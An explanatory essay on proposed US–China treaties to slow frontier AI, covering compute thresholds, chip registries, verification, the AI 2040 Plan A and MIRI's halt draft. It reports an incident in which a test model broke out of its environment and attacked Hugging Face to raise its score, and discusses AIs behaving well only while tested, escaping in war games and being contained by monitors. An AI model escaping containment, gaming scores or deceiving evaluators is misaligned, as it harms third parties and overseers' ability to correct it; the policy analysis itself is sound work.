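# An International Treaty on Frontier AI: Why It Is Thought Unlikely, and the Transparency Measures Pursued First

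## Frontier AI, computing power and the kinds of agreement proposed

A treaty on frontier AI would be a binding agreement between states to limit how fast or how far the most capable AI systems develop, with checks that each party complies. No such treaty exists. Governments have endorsed several sets of AI principles since 2019, and the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI and human rights in 2024, but none of these texts caps the development of any model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) observe in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that many official efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The stricter proposals depend mostly on the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based.

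"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models each year. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Several say they aim to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, defined superintelligence in an interview with the law and policy outlet Lawfare as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. Most treaty proposals aim to delay or prevent superintelligence.

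### Training, inference and compute

AI developers use their computers mainly for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by running it on enormous amounts of data and practice tasks and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its results get better. Inference runs a finished model to answer a user's question or do other work. A large training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange data, while inference splits into many smaller jobs that need less of this traffic. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between chips would therefore make a data center extremely inefficient for training but still able to serve customers. If he is right, a treaty could stop developers from training new models while letting them keep running existing ones.

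Both jobs use computing power, or compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and a training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses. (A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.) The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten thousand of them working at 40 percent of their peak for a month do about 10²⁵.

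Regulators care about this total because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, a pattern known as scaling laws. A threshold in FLOP works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Scholefield and colleagues list the thresholds in law and in the main proposals. The European Union's AI Act places models above 10²⁵ FLOP in its category of "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on models above 10²⁶, and a California bill that the governor vetoed would have started at the same figure. Treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds, at 10²⁵, 10²⁴, 10²³ and in one case 10²¹. The ten thousand chips above would take about ten months to reach 10²⁶ and about four minutes to reach 10²¹.

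A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger. Scaling laws describe only what developers have observed so far, and better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal, which sets the threshold at 10²¹, would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it.

### Why chips are a point of control

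Treaty designers chose compute largely because the other ingredients of AI are hard to police. Anyone who has an algorithm or a set of model weights can copy it across a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier paper that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, sellers can refuse to supply it, and inspectors can count it.

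The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), only a few companies design the chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. One Dutch company supplies the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the AI Futures Project's plans. Rules binding these few firms would cover nearly every new AI chip. Alexander calls control of the new supply "easy", though he is imagining a world where the US and Chinese governments both want it.

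Ownership is concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Cost helps explain why so few firms build at this scale. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center takes about $44 billion of capital per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of which goes on computing hardware. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so regulators would learn where the chips are but little about how they are used from a reporting rule that covered only owners. In September 2026, Epoch AI began a separate series on use with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and inference.

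The data centers that hold frontier hardware draw as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes how its researchers track their construction through satellite images and permits. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Kokotajlo gave an advocate's estimate that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare. Epoch AI cautions that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can together account for a significant amount of power, so searches from outside work best for the largest sites.

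### From voluntary statements to a halt

The measures under discussion run from promises that cost almost nothing to a ban on further progress.

| Measure | What it asks of a company | What it asks of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary statement | Publish a safety policy, which it may rewrite at will | Endorse principles |
| Required disclosure | Tell the public or a regulator about its models, risks and incidents, under penalty | Pass a law and staff an office that can understand the reports |
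| Compute accounting | Report the AI chips it makes, sells or holds, and their location | Keep a registry and search for chips missing from it |
| Verification | Open its data centers to inspectors and monitoring devices | Let a rival's inspectors in, and train its own |
| Limits on training | Stay under a ceiling, or win approval to pass it | Enforce the ceiling at home and accept it for government projects |
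| Halt | Stop building more capable models, and stop some kinds of research | Enforce the ban at home and help to enforce it abroad |

The first two already exist. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), three American states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026. These frameworks are documents in which a developer explains how it handles severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills, European rules and company policies up to June 2026, and describes broad agreement on the outline but continuing disputes over definitions and scope.

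The usual proposal for compute accounting is a chip registry. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow who worked with the AI Futures Project, describes one in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog. It would list every AI chip above a set speed, with its owner and location. The United States could begin alone. Its intelligence agencies could look for foreign data centers, which "are (currently) large and run hot", and the Defense Production Act probably gives the government power to demand the domestic figures. Officials could later compare the result with a Chinese registry.

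Verification is the first measure that would involve inspection by a rival. Marsh suggests that the two countries start by agreeing to share information about AI progress and check each other's large data centers, with no limit on what either may build. He also wants public money for an "inference-only" retrofit, equipment that lets a data center run models from an approved list and blocks the training of new ones. If unplugging the chips were the only way to prove compliance, he argues, AI companies would lose their main source of revenue and would lobby hard against any deal. Installing the equipment quickly would require an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

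Proposed treaties would limit training in different ways. Scholefield and colleagues propose a compute threshold above which developers must pass audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would provide oversight and could pause any project whose risks it judged unacceptable. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those they review, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

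The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research until developers can safely go further. People would keep the AI applications they already have.

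The first four measures in the table slow AI development only through the work of complying with them. A ceiling or a halt is designed to slow it, but neither would be of much use between governments that distrust each other without a record of the chips and a way to check it. A chip registry can therefore appeal both to people who want a treaty and to people who hope one will never be needed.

### Plans A, B, C, D and S

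People who debate these measures often refer to strategies by letter. The letters come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in October 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It sorts strategies by the political will each one needs. Plan A needs the most because governments must cooperate across borders. Plan B requires the United States government to care enough to secure time for safety work. Plan C requires only a leading company that will use its lead over competitors to work on safety. Plan D assumes very little support from anyone in charge and leaves the work to a small team inside a company.

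The AI Futures Project uses the same letters, but the names attached to them have changed. In Marsh's post, "burn the lead" is another name for Plan B, in which the American government builds a lead of a year or more and then uses that time for research into keeping AI under control, while sabotaging projects that will not cooperate. In the project's main proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, "Burn the Lead" is Plan C.

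Kokotajlo described the newer set of plans in Lawfare, from fastest to slowest. Plan D is a race at full pace. Under Plan C, the leading American companies slow down by a few months at most, because he estimated their lead over China at only about six months. Plan B adds measures to slow China against its will, which could range from strict export controls to cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. Plan A is a verified deal with China that holds superintelligence back until about 2040 while the use of AI keeps growing. Plan S, for "shut it all down", is an international halt. It is not in Greenblatt's series, but it would need at least as much cooperation as Plan A. Kokotajlo conceded that the list leaves out some possibilities, such as a country slowing down by itself and hoping that others follow.

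The AI Futures Project judged Plan A the best of Plans A to D and also the least likely. Marsh said so in his post, calling Plan A "much better" than the rest and naming C or D as the probable outcome, and most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with him. Hamamoto reports that five *AI 2040* authors later gave Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance and Plan D a 25 to 50 percent chance. The project's announcement of *AI 2040* describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Hamamoto, the authors think Plan S, a shutdown, might be better than Plan A, but they recommend A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so into another race.

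### Four positions

The AI Futures Project supports a *verified slowdown*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report on the release of the project's plan, the group hopes for "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely" instead of a secret race.

Supporters of a halt think Plan A would still lead to disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects responses to the plan, including one from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares admires the document but expects humans working with AIs on the control problem to settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He hopes an attempt at Plan A would produce enough evidence to turn world leaders toward Plan S.

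Those who want *no slowing agreement* have less in common with each other. Some critics in the same collection doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would be close to all-powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote of an "epistemic chasm" between himself and people who believe otherwise. Others trust the market to make AI safe, or think controls on compute lead toward authoritarian government.

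Supporters of the *transparency first* position want to put off the question of a slowdown and get information and government expertise now. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in the 23 recommendations of *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They wrote it after more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. One recommendation is that American officials use their existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Kokotajlo has moved partly toward this position on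 the order of steps. He told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

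## The case for a comprehensive treaty

AI companies already use AI to write code and help with research, and treaty advocates expect them to automate the rest of AI research before long. Each generation of models could then build the next one faster, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo put even odds on the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. He thinks that if companies are still racing at that point, humans will more likely than not lose control of the resulting AIs.

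Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault. Kokotajlo argues for slowing down because this does not work with an AI smart enough to know when researchers are testing it. An AI with the wrong goals could behave well until nobody could correct it. Researchers would also need time to stop and repeat training runs whenever their safety methods failed on a new design. A safe design might need more computing power than an unsafe one, which would add more time. Kokotajlo called it absurd to expect all this to fit into three months, and he was unsure that even ten years would be enough if humans did all the research.

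Kokotajlo pointed to a recent incident at OpenAI. A model that the company was testing on a hard hacking task broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which seemed likely to have the answers. The model appears to have been aiming only for a high score, so the incident is better evidence that developers can fail to contain a model than that models form long-range plans. Kokotajlo expects more ambitious failures as companies train models on longer tasks.

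A company that accepts this argument still has a reason to race, because its competitors would pass it if it stopped alone. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the halt agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They also argue that governments need not be sure of a disaster to act. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent and would kill far fewer people. Nobody can calculate the true probability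 of an AI disaster, but the argument requires only that it is not tiny.

### Plan A step by step

*AI 2040: Plan A* tells a story year by year, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Its six authors assumed that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when that benefits it. They therefore had to explain why China would agree to joint regulation, but could assume that the United States would. In the story, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces an American president that the United States cannot control AI while racing China, and the president proposes a joint system of regulation.

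The design has to work even if each side tries its hardest to cheat. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would proceed roughly as follows.

1. They take joint control of new chips. Designers and factories may ship only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check the deliveries.
2. They locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers too large and power-hungry to hide, and sales records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them.
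3. They move those chips into licensed data centers ("whitesites") that the other side's auditors can enter. Monitoring equipment, which Alexander expects to take one or two years to get ready, lets each government see what the other's chips are doing.
4. From the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, and people all over the world can use the new models.
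5. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AI is about as good as the top human experts.
6. They use huge numbers of these expert-level AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Superintelligence follows in about 2040, once they are confident of the solution.

Without the deal, the AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030, so the plan buys ten years.

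At 98.5 percent coverage, 15,000 of every million chips would remain hidden. The paper accepts this because, it argues, a project using so few chips could not catch up with the monitored projects for more than a decade. It also assumes the worst case, in which a government has hidden as many chips as it can and is using them to train dangerous military AI.

The plan's main gamble is to pause AI development at the level of human experts. During that pause, safety would depend mostly on containment, so the AIs would not need to have exactly the right goals. Operators would keep them in guarded data centers with outgoing connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries would monitor their work and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. The plan therefore needs AIs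 that are capable enough to solve alignment but weak enough to contain, and nobody has yet shown that such a level of ability exists.

The pause would apply to how capable the AIs are, and companies could still run more copies of them. The argument is that an AI able to do a skilled person's job is in effect an extra worker, and that the number of such workers could double every year as factories made more chips and robots. In the story, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, until governments cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power and robots. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a "citizens' dividend" from the state. Alexander grants that anyone who doubts AI could cause such growth will also doubt that the world needs the plan.

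Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan rests on four principles. The most important is to gain time by banning intelligence explosions, so that AI improves at about the pace of the past two decades. The second is total research transparency, under which companies publish what happens in their training data centers but keep customers' conversations and model weights private. The third is to spread AI broadly, which largely follows from the others because companies in other countries can catch up if the leaders cannot race ahead or hide their methods. The last is to make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, both sides return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed.

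Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, watch how the others regulated theirs, and object when it saw something dangerous. There would be no world regulator. Other countries with large AI programs or a role in making chips would join over a year or two.

The AI Futures Project has tested some of this in about a hundred war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of the games started with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and those ended better on average. Because the organizers wrote the agreement into the rules, the results cannot show that real governments would reach one. Kokotajlo recalled that in about two of these games, the players limited computing power without checking what companies used it for. They made little progress on alignment, a new American administration lifted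 the limits, and the AIs took over.

### Why the two governments might sign

Kokotajlo gave three reasons for Washington to want a deal and thinks any one of them should be enough. The first is the risk of losing control of AI. The second is the concentration of power inside the United States. Whoever commanded the first superintelligence, whether a company's chief executive or a president, might no longer need anyone's consent. An official who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy should therefore also worry about whether it would remain one. Even someone who hoped to hold that power could not be sure of getting it. The third is the risk of war, because a country that expected to become helpless once its rival had superintelligence would have a motive to attack beforehand.

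He acknowledges that Beijing has less reason to sign today. He thinks China's leaders probably worry little about losing control of AI and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds after more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, or if they concluded that America's larger supply of chips would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived. They would then prefer an enforced tie to a probable defeat.

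This argument depends on who is ahead. If Chinese companies catch up, or if Chinese leaders merely believe they will, China loses its main reason to sign and the United States gains one. A deal is most attractive to both countries when neither feels sure of winning. Kokotajlo guessed that the United States was less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

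The proposed terms give something to each country. Research transparency would hand American training methods to China. Kokotajlo called this a serious concession, though a smaller one than it seems, because he assumes Chinese intelligence services already steal most of those methods. In return, the deal would lock in some of America's advantage in computing power. He has no firm view on the exact terms and expects negotiators to add and remove concessions until both sides accept.

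Kokotajlo imagines the treaty working day to day something like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, planning together while still spying on each other. The two countries were close to being enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and he uses this example to argue that a shock can make an unthinkable partnership normal. In many of his group's war games, the players turned to a joint shutdown after an AI had escaped, though usually too late for it to help.

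### Mutually assured compute destruction

A slowdown could make a later race more dangerous, because factories would go on making chips while the deal lasted and a resumed race would run on far more computing power. Kokotajlo gave the example of a company that is one year away from superintelligence in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the extra chips might let the same company finish in a month. Researchers would then have less time to notice a mistake than if there had been no deal.

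Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the data centers the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo's group calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The group proposes two methods and recommends using both.

One is a kill switch, under which American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If either country stopped sending codes, the other's chips would stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander describes the same requirement as cryptographic software that would eventually let either government halt the chips at any time. Neither country would need to use military force, but each would worry that the other had found a way around the software.

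The other way is to build the data centers where the rival can reach them. The United States might put new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China might put new ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could send troops to seize the sites near its border, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before the troops arrived. This arrangement is harder to hack than one enforced by software. Kokotajlo also thinks a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on data centers outside Washington.

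The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo says they need not be Canada or Mongolia, and he expects some governments to volunteer in return for money, part-ownership or a say in how AI develops. Hosting would also give them power, since they too could seize the chips. He admits that disputes over who would be allowed to destroy what could prevent a deal.

Critics of the plan have concentrated on the gap between a first complaint and this last resort. The plan describes in detail how each government would see what the other was doing, but it gives no procedure for deciding what is allowed. Suppose a Chinese company starts work on AI that keeps learning on the job, a change that might defeat existing safety methods. Scientists around the world spot the work in the published records and raise the alarm. The US government wants it stopped, but the Chinese regulator thinks it is fine. Kokotajlo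 says the two governments would then argue, bargain and perhaps threaten tariffs. Most treaties exist to replace such contests with a more predictable process, such as a panel or a vote. Before signing, a government would want to know how disputes end, because the treaty would put much of its economy within a rival's reach. The omission would also be hard to repair, because any rule for breaking a tie between the two dominant members would give one of them a reason to reject it.

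The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in another way. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows the other can see them, but a dangerous training run gives no such signal. Governments would have to rely on AI experts, who often disagree about what is dangerous, and a rival could never be sure what would trigger the destruction of its data centers.

A government could also trigger the destruction of both countries' data centers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might gain from doing so if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's. Chinese leaders might fear that an erratic American president would do it on impulse. Leaders on both sides would be accepting a definite new vulnerability in return for protection from a danger that many of them still regard as speculative.

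The researcher Tom Davidson has raised the opposite worry, that neither country would ever carry out the threat. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by striking back, but a country that catches its rival breaking an AI agreement can still save its own data centers by doing nothing. The more its economy relies on them, the more tempted it is to hold back.

Kokotajlo answered several of these points when 80,000 Hours put them to him. He hopes that the arguments between governments would develop into a formal process run by experts, but he expects raw bargaining at first and prefers to plan for that. He agreed with the critics about ambiguous dangers, and his group's greatest fear is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be deadly. Published research would at least let rival companies and independent scientists challenge a mistaken approval. He advised anyone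 who found the remaining risk unacceptable to support a shutdown. He also accepted that deterrence could fail, because a future president who was persuaded that superintelligence was safe might go ahead and dare other governments to respond. He thought those governments would hold back only if they believed the risk was fairly low, and by then everyone would have had several more years to prepare.

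That reply assumes that governments can judge the risk, which the critics doubt. His protection against misuse is that a country that destroys a rival's data centers risks losing its own, but this works well only while the two countries would suffer about equally. The objections suggest that the plan's inspections are much more fully worked out than its politics, though they do not show that the plan is worse than an open race.

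Davidson's alternative would avoid part of the problem by banning new data centers while letting companies keep improving their software. If that deal collapsed, a country that wanted to race would first have to spend years building data centers. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable variant but prefers his own proposal. He said that chips can be switched off but an algorithm can't be uninvented, and he expects new kinds of AI to break safety methods more often than larger numbers of familiar ones. Spare chips would also help if the safest design turned out to need ten times as much computing power.

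### Regulating at home first

In the published scenario, the United States negotiates with China before it seriously restrains its own AI companies. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this concedes too much, because many Americans already want strict rules on AI whatever China does. His criticism helped persuade Kokotajlo to put American regulation first.

He thinks China would take a request more seriously from a government that had already made sacrifices of its own. Rules at home would also bring benefits immediately, which matters because a breakthrough might come while diplomats were still talking. One rule he suggested would require the largest developers to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He guessed that about half now goes to research and training, and that the change would slow progress by 25 to 50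 percent. Officials could check the split without understanding the research.

China might catch up if American rules slowed American developers, but Kokotajlo expects it to gain only a little, because Chinese developers rely so much on ideas they copy, steal or otherwise learn from American ones. Slowing the American frontier would therefore slow both countries. He offered these numbers off the top of his head, and his reasoning holds only while Chinese companies are followers. Once they could lead, American rules would no longer slow them, and there would again be a case for an agreement.

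### The halt treaty

Researchers at MIRI reject raising a ceiling in steps, and in November 2025 they proposed a halt that could last for decades. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out a very similar plan in fifteen articles. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI.

Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Developers had already exceeded these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running such models for customers but could not train another on that scale.

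The limits on chips are just as strict. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place it in a monitored facility. The treaty draft gives governments 120 days to move all such clusters. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, the reporting threshold, and about five years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. A small group with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore pass the reporting threshold unnoticed but would struggle to reach the ban. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

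The most unusual part of the treaty draft would restrict research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, training on ordinary consumer hardware, and kinds of AI beyond machine learning. An international agency would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. To check compliance, it could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Developers of specialized systems, such as self-driving cars or medical tools, could apply for exemptions.

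The authors say they dislike restricting research, but they see no other way to make a limit on computing power last. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, developers could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about twelve hours. No inspectorate could watch every machine of that size, and the authors would not want one to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

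Scher and colleagues give several reasons for stopping now instead of advancing carefully. Nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability, so a limit on training that is raised over time could pass the danger point before anyone knew where it was. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how companies trained new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks. They also doubt that AI can safely do the alignment research, because any AI capable enough to solve the problem may be unsafe to use. This directly challenges Plan A, which relies on finding a level of capability that is high enough for the research but still safe.

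The draft treaty is more specific than Plan A about disputes. A country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A council of 15 countries could then order an inspection by majority vote, and the accused country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. Washington and Beijing might both refuse this procedure, since either could be outvoted on a matter it regards as vital. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the United States and China in charge of a smaller council, but that leaves the problem of a tie between them.

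Enforcement would also be harsher. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence, even in a country outside the treaty. All members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, though a government whose territory had just been attacked might not keep that promise. Plan A's remote data centers are meant to spare governments this choice. A country could leave the halt treaty only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters.

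Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a comprehensive treaty the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers that an authoritarian could abuse. They consider these outcomes better than a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people at one company, or by nobody. They also say that the political will does not exist yet. They would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the stricter terms as concern grew.

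### How long an agreement can last

The two camps agree on much of the danger but disagree, mainly about how long governments would keep to a deal and what they should do in the meantime.

Alexander thinks a deal could last a decade or two. Governments fall out, as they did over nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran. A secret project on the missing 1.5 percent of chips might reach superintelligence after a little more than ten years. Training also keeps getting cheaper, and once a university laboratory could build a dangerous model, neither side could verify what the other was doing. He adds, in a point not found in the plan's main text, that every year of delay leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent. On this view, a halt with no end date would waste the time gained, so governments should use that time to make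 careful progress.

Scher and colleagues share many of these fears. They acknowledge that their agreement might fail before it achieved its purpose, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a secret project and abandoning the deal to build superintelligence themselves. They try to remove the causes of failure, above all by stopping the research that makes training cheaper. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Governments would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked.

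Plan A would slow the invention of new algorithms but publish the ones that companies used, so every small laboratory and secret project would have access to a breakthrough. Supporters of a halt would instead prevent such breakthroughs. Kokotajlo objects that if all the open projects stop, a secret one that keeps working will eventually pass them, whereas under Plan A the open projects can speed up just enough to stay ahead. He admits that they could not go very fast, because the secret project would be copying them.

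They also disagree about what the time gained would achieve. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, so a ten-year halt might end with the problem unsolved and the race starting again. He thinks a billion expert-level AIs working at a hundred times human speed could solve it in a few years, provided they were honest. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of the AIs' honesty. If they are right, Plan A could produce a convincing but false solution.

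A stricter halt would make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues considered this option but chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. A country that withdrew from their treaty could therefore start training quickly.

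Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep a stable agreement for decades. He does not regard his own proposal, Plan A, as safe, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt it. Plan A would let the pause at expert level continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Its supporters would then need the long-lasting agreement they now think unrealistic, and AI would already be far more capable than it is today.

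## How likely a comprehensive treaty is, and why skeptics expect none

Most published odds on a treaty come from people who want one. Five of the six *AI 2040* authors put the odds of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent, according to a supplement by one of them, Eli Lifland. Dave Friedman's newsletter essay attacking the plan, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the same range. Kokotajlo gave a higher range, 5 to 20 percent, when 80,000 Hours asked him whether AI companies would use their influence to kill the plan's transparency rules.

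The two ranges probably describe the same set of guesses. Kokotajlo was recalling "quick numbers" from a supplement, and he gave them as the odds of Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes than Plan A alone. He may also have remembered the numbers as slightly more favorable to the plan than they were. His 15 percent risk of total catastrophe under Plan A is lower than the written estimates, which, according to Hamamoto, leave a 19 to 30 percent chance that AIs with the wrong goals take over. The written figures are better to quote, but they may change too, since Kokotajlo had already altered his estimate of adoption, according to Lawfare's introduction to its interview with him.

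Hamamoto also reports Lifland's own estimates of how each plan would turn out if governments tried it from early 2029.

| Plan | Odds that it happens (five authors) | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover if tried (Lifland) | Chance of a great future if tried (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: American regulation, no sabotage | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
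| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Hamamoto first reported the 42 percent figure as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success. He later corrected himself, because the figure applies only if governments have already adopted the plan.

These numbers explain why Lifland and his coauthors campaign for a treaty they think will probably not happen. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by almost half a point. Moving it from Plan D to Plan C+ would add a fifth of a point. Domestic regulation is therefore the better goal for advocates if the same effort would raise its probability more than about 2.4 times as much as the treaty's. That ratio is rough, since Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates.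 Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the coauthors, as saying that Plan A "isn't likely to happen, but pushing for something like this seems worthwhile". Greenblatt added that even a partial or badly run version would help.

The supplement counts Plan S, the international halt, under "Other", so it has no row of its own. Some comprehensive treaty is therefore more likely than Plan A alone, though the published ranges do not show by how much.

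### Whether a deal would last

Friedman also reports that the project's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. This figure presumably applies only if governments sign, since an agreement must exist before it can collapse. If so, a signed deal has about a 52 percent chance of lasting ten years without serious impairment. Multiplying 3 and 15 percent by 0.52 gives chances of about 1.6 and 7.8 percent that governments will sign a deal and it will last that long. Kokotajlo's looser range gives 2.6 to 10.4 percent.

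The multiplication applies the same risk of collapse to all five authors' estimates. Someone who gives Plan A a 15 percent chance may also think it less likely to collapse than someone who gives it 3 percent does, and the true spread would then be wider.

Spread evenly over ten years, a 48 percent risk comes to about 6 percent a year. At that rate, a deal signed in 2029 would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the two main objections that Plan A's supporters have to a halt is that it would collapse. These odds weaken that objection, because Plan A might not last much longer than a halt. Its supporters rely on the claim that it would have produced years of alignment research by the time it broke down.

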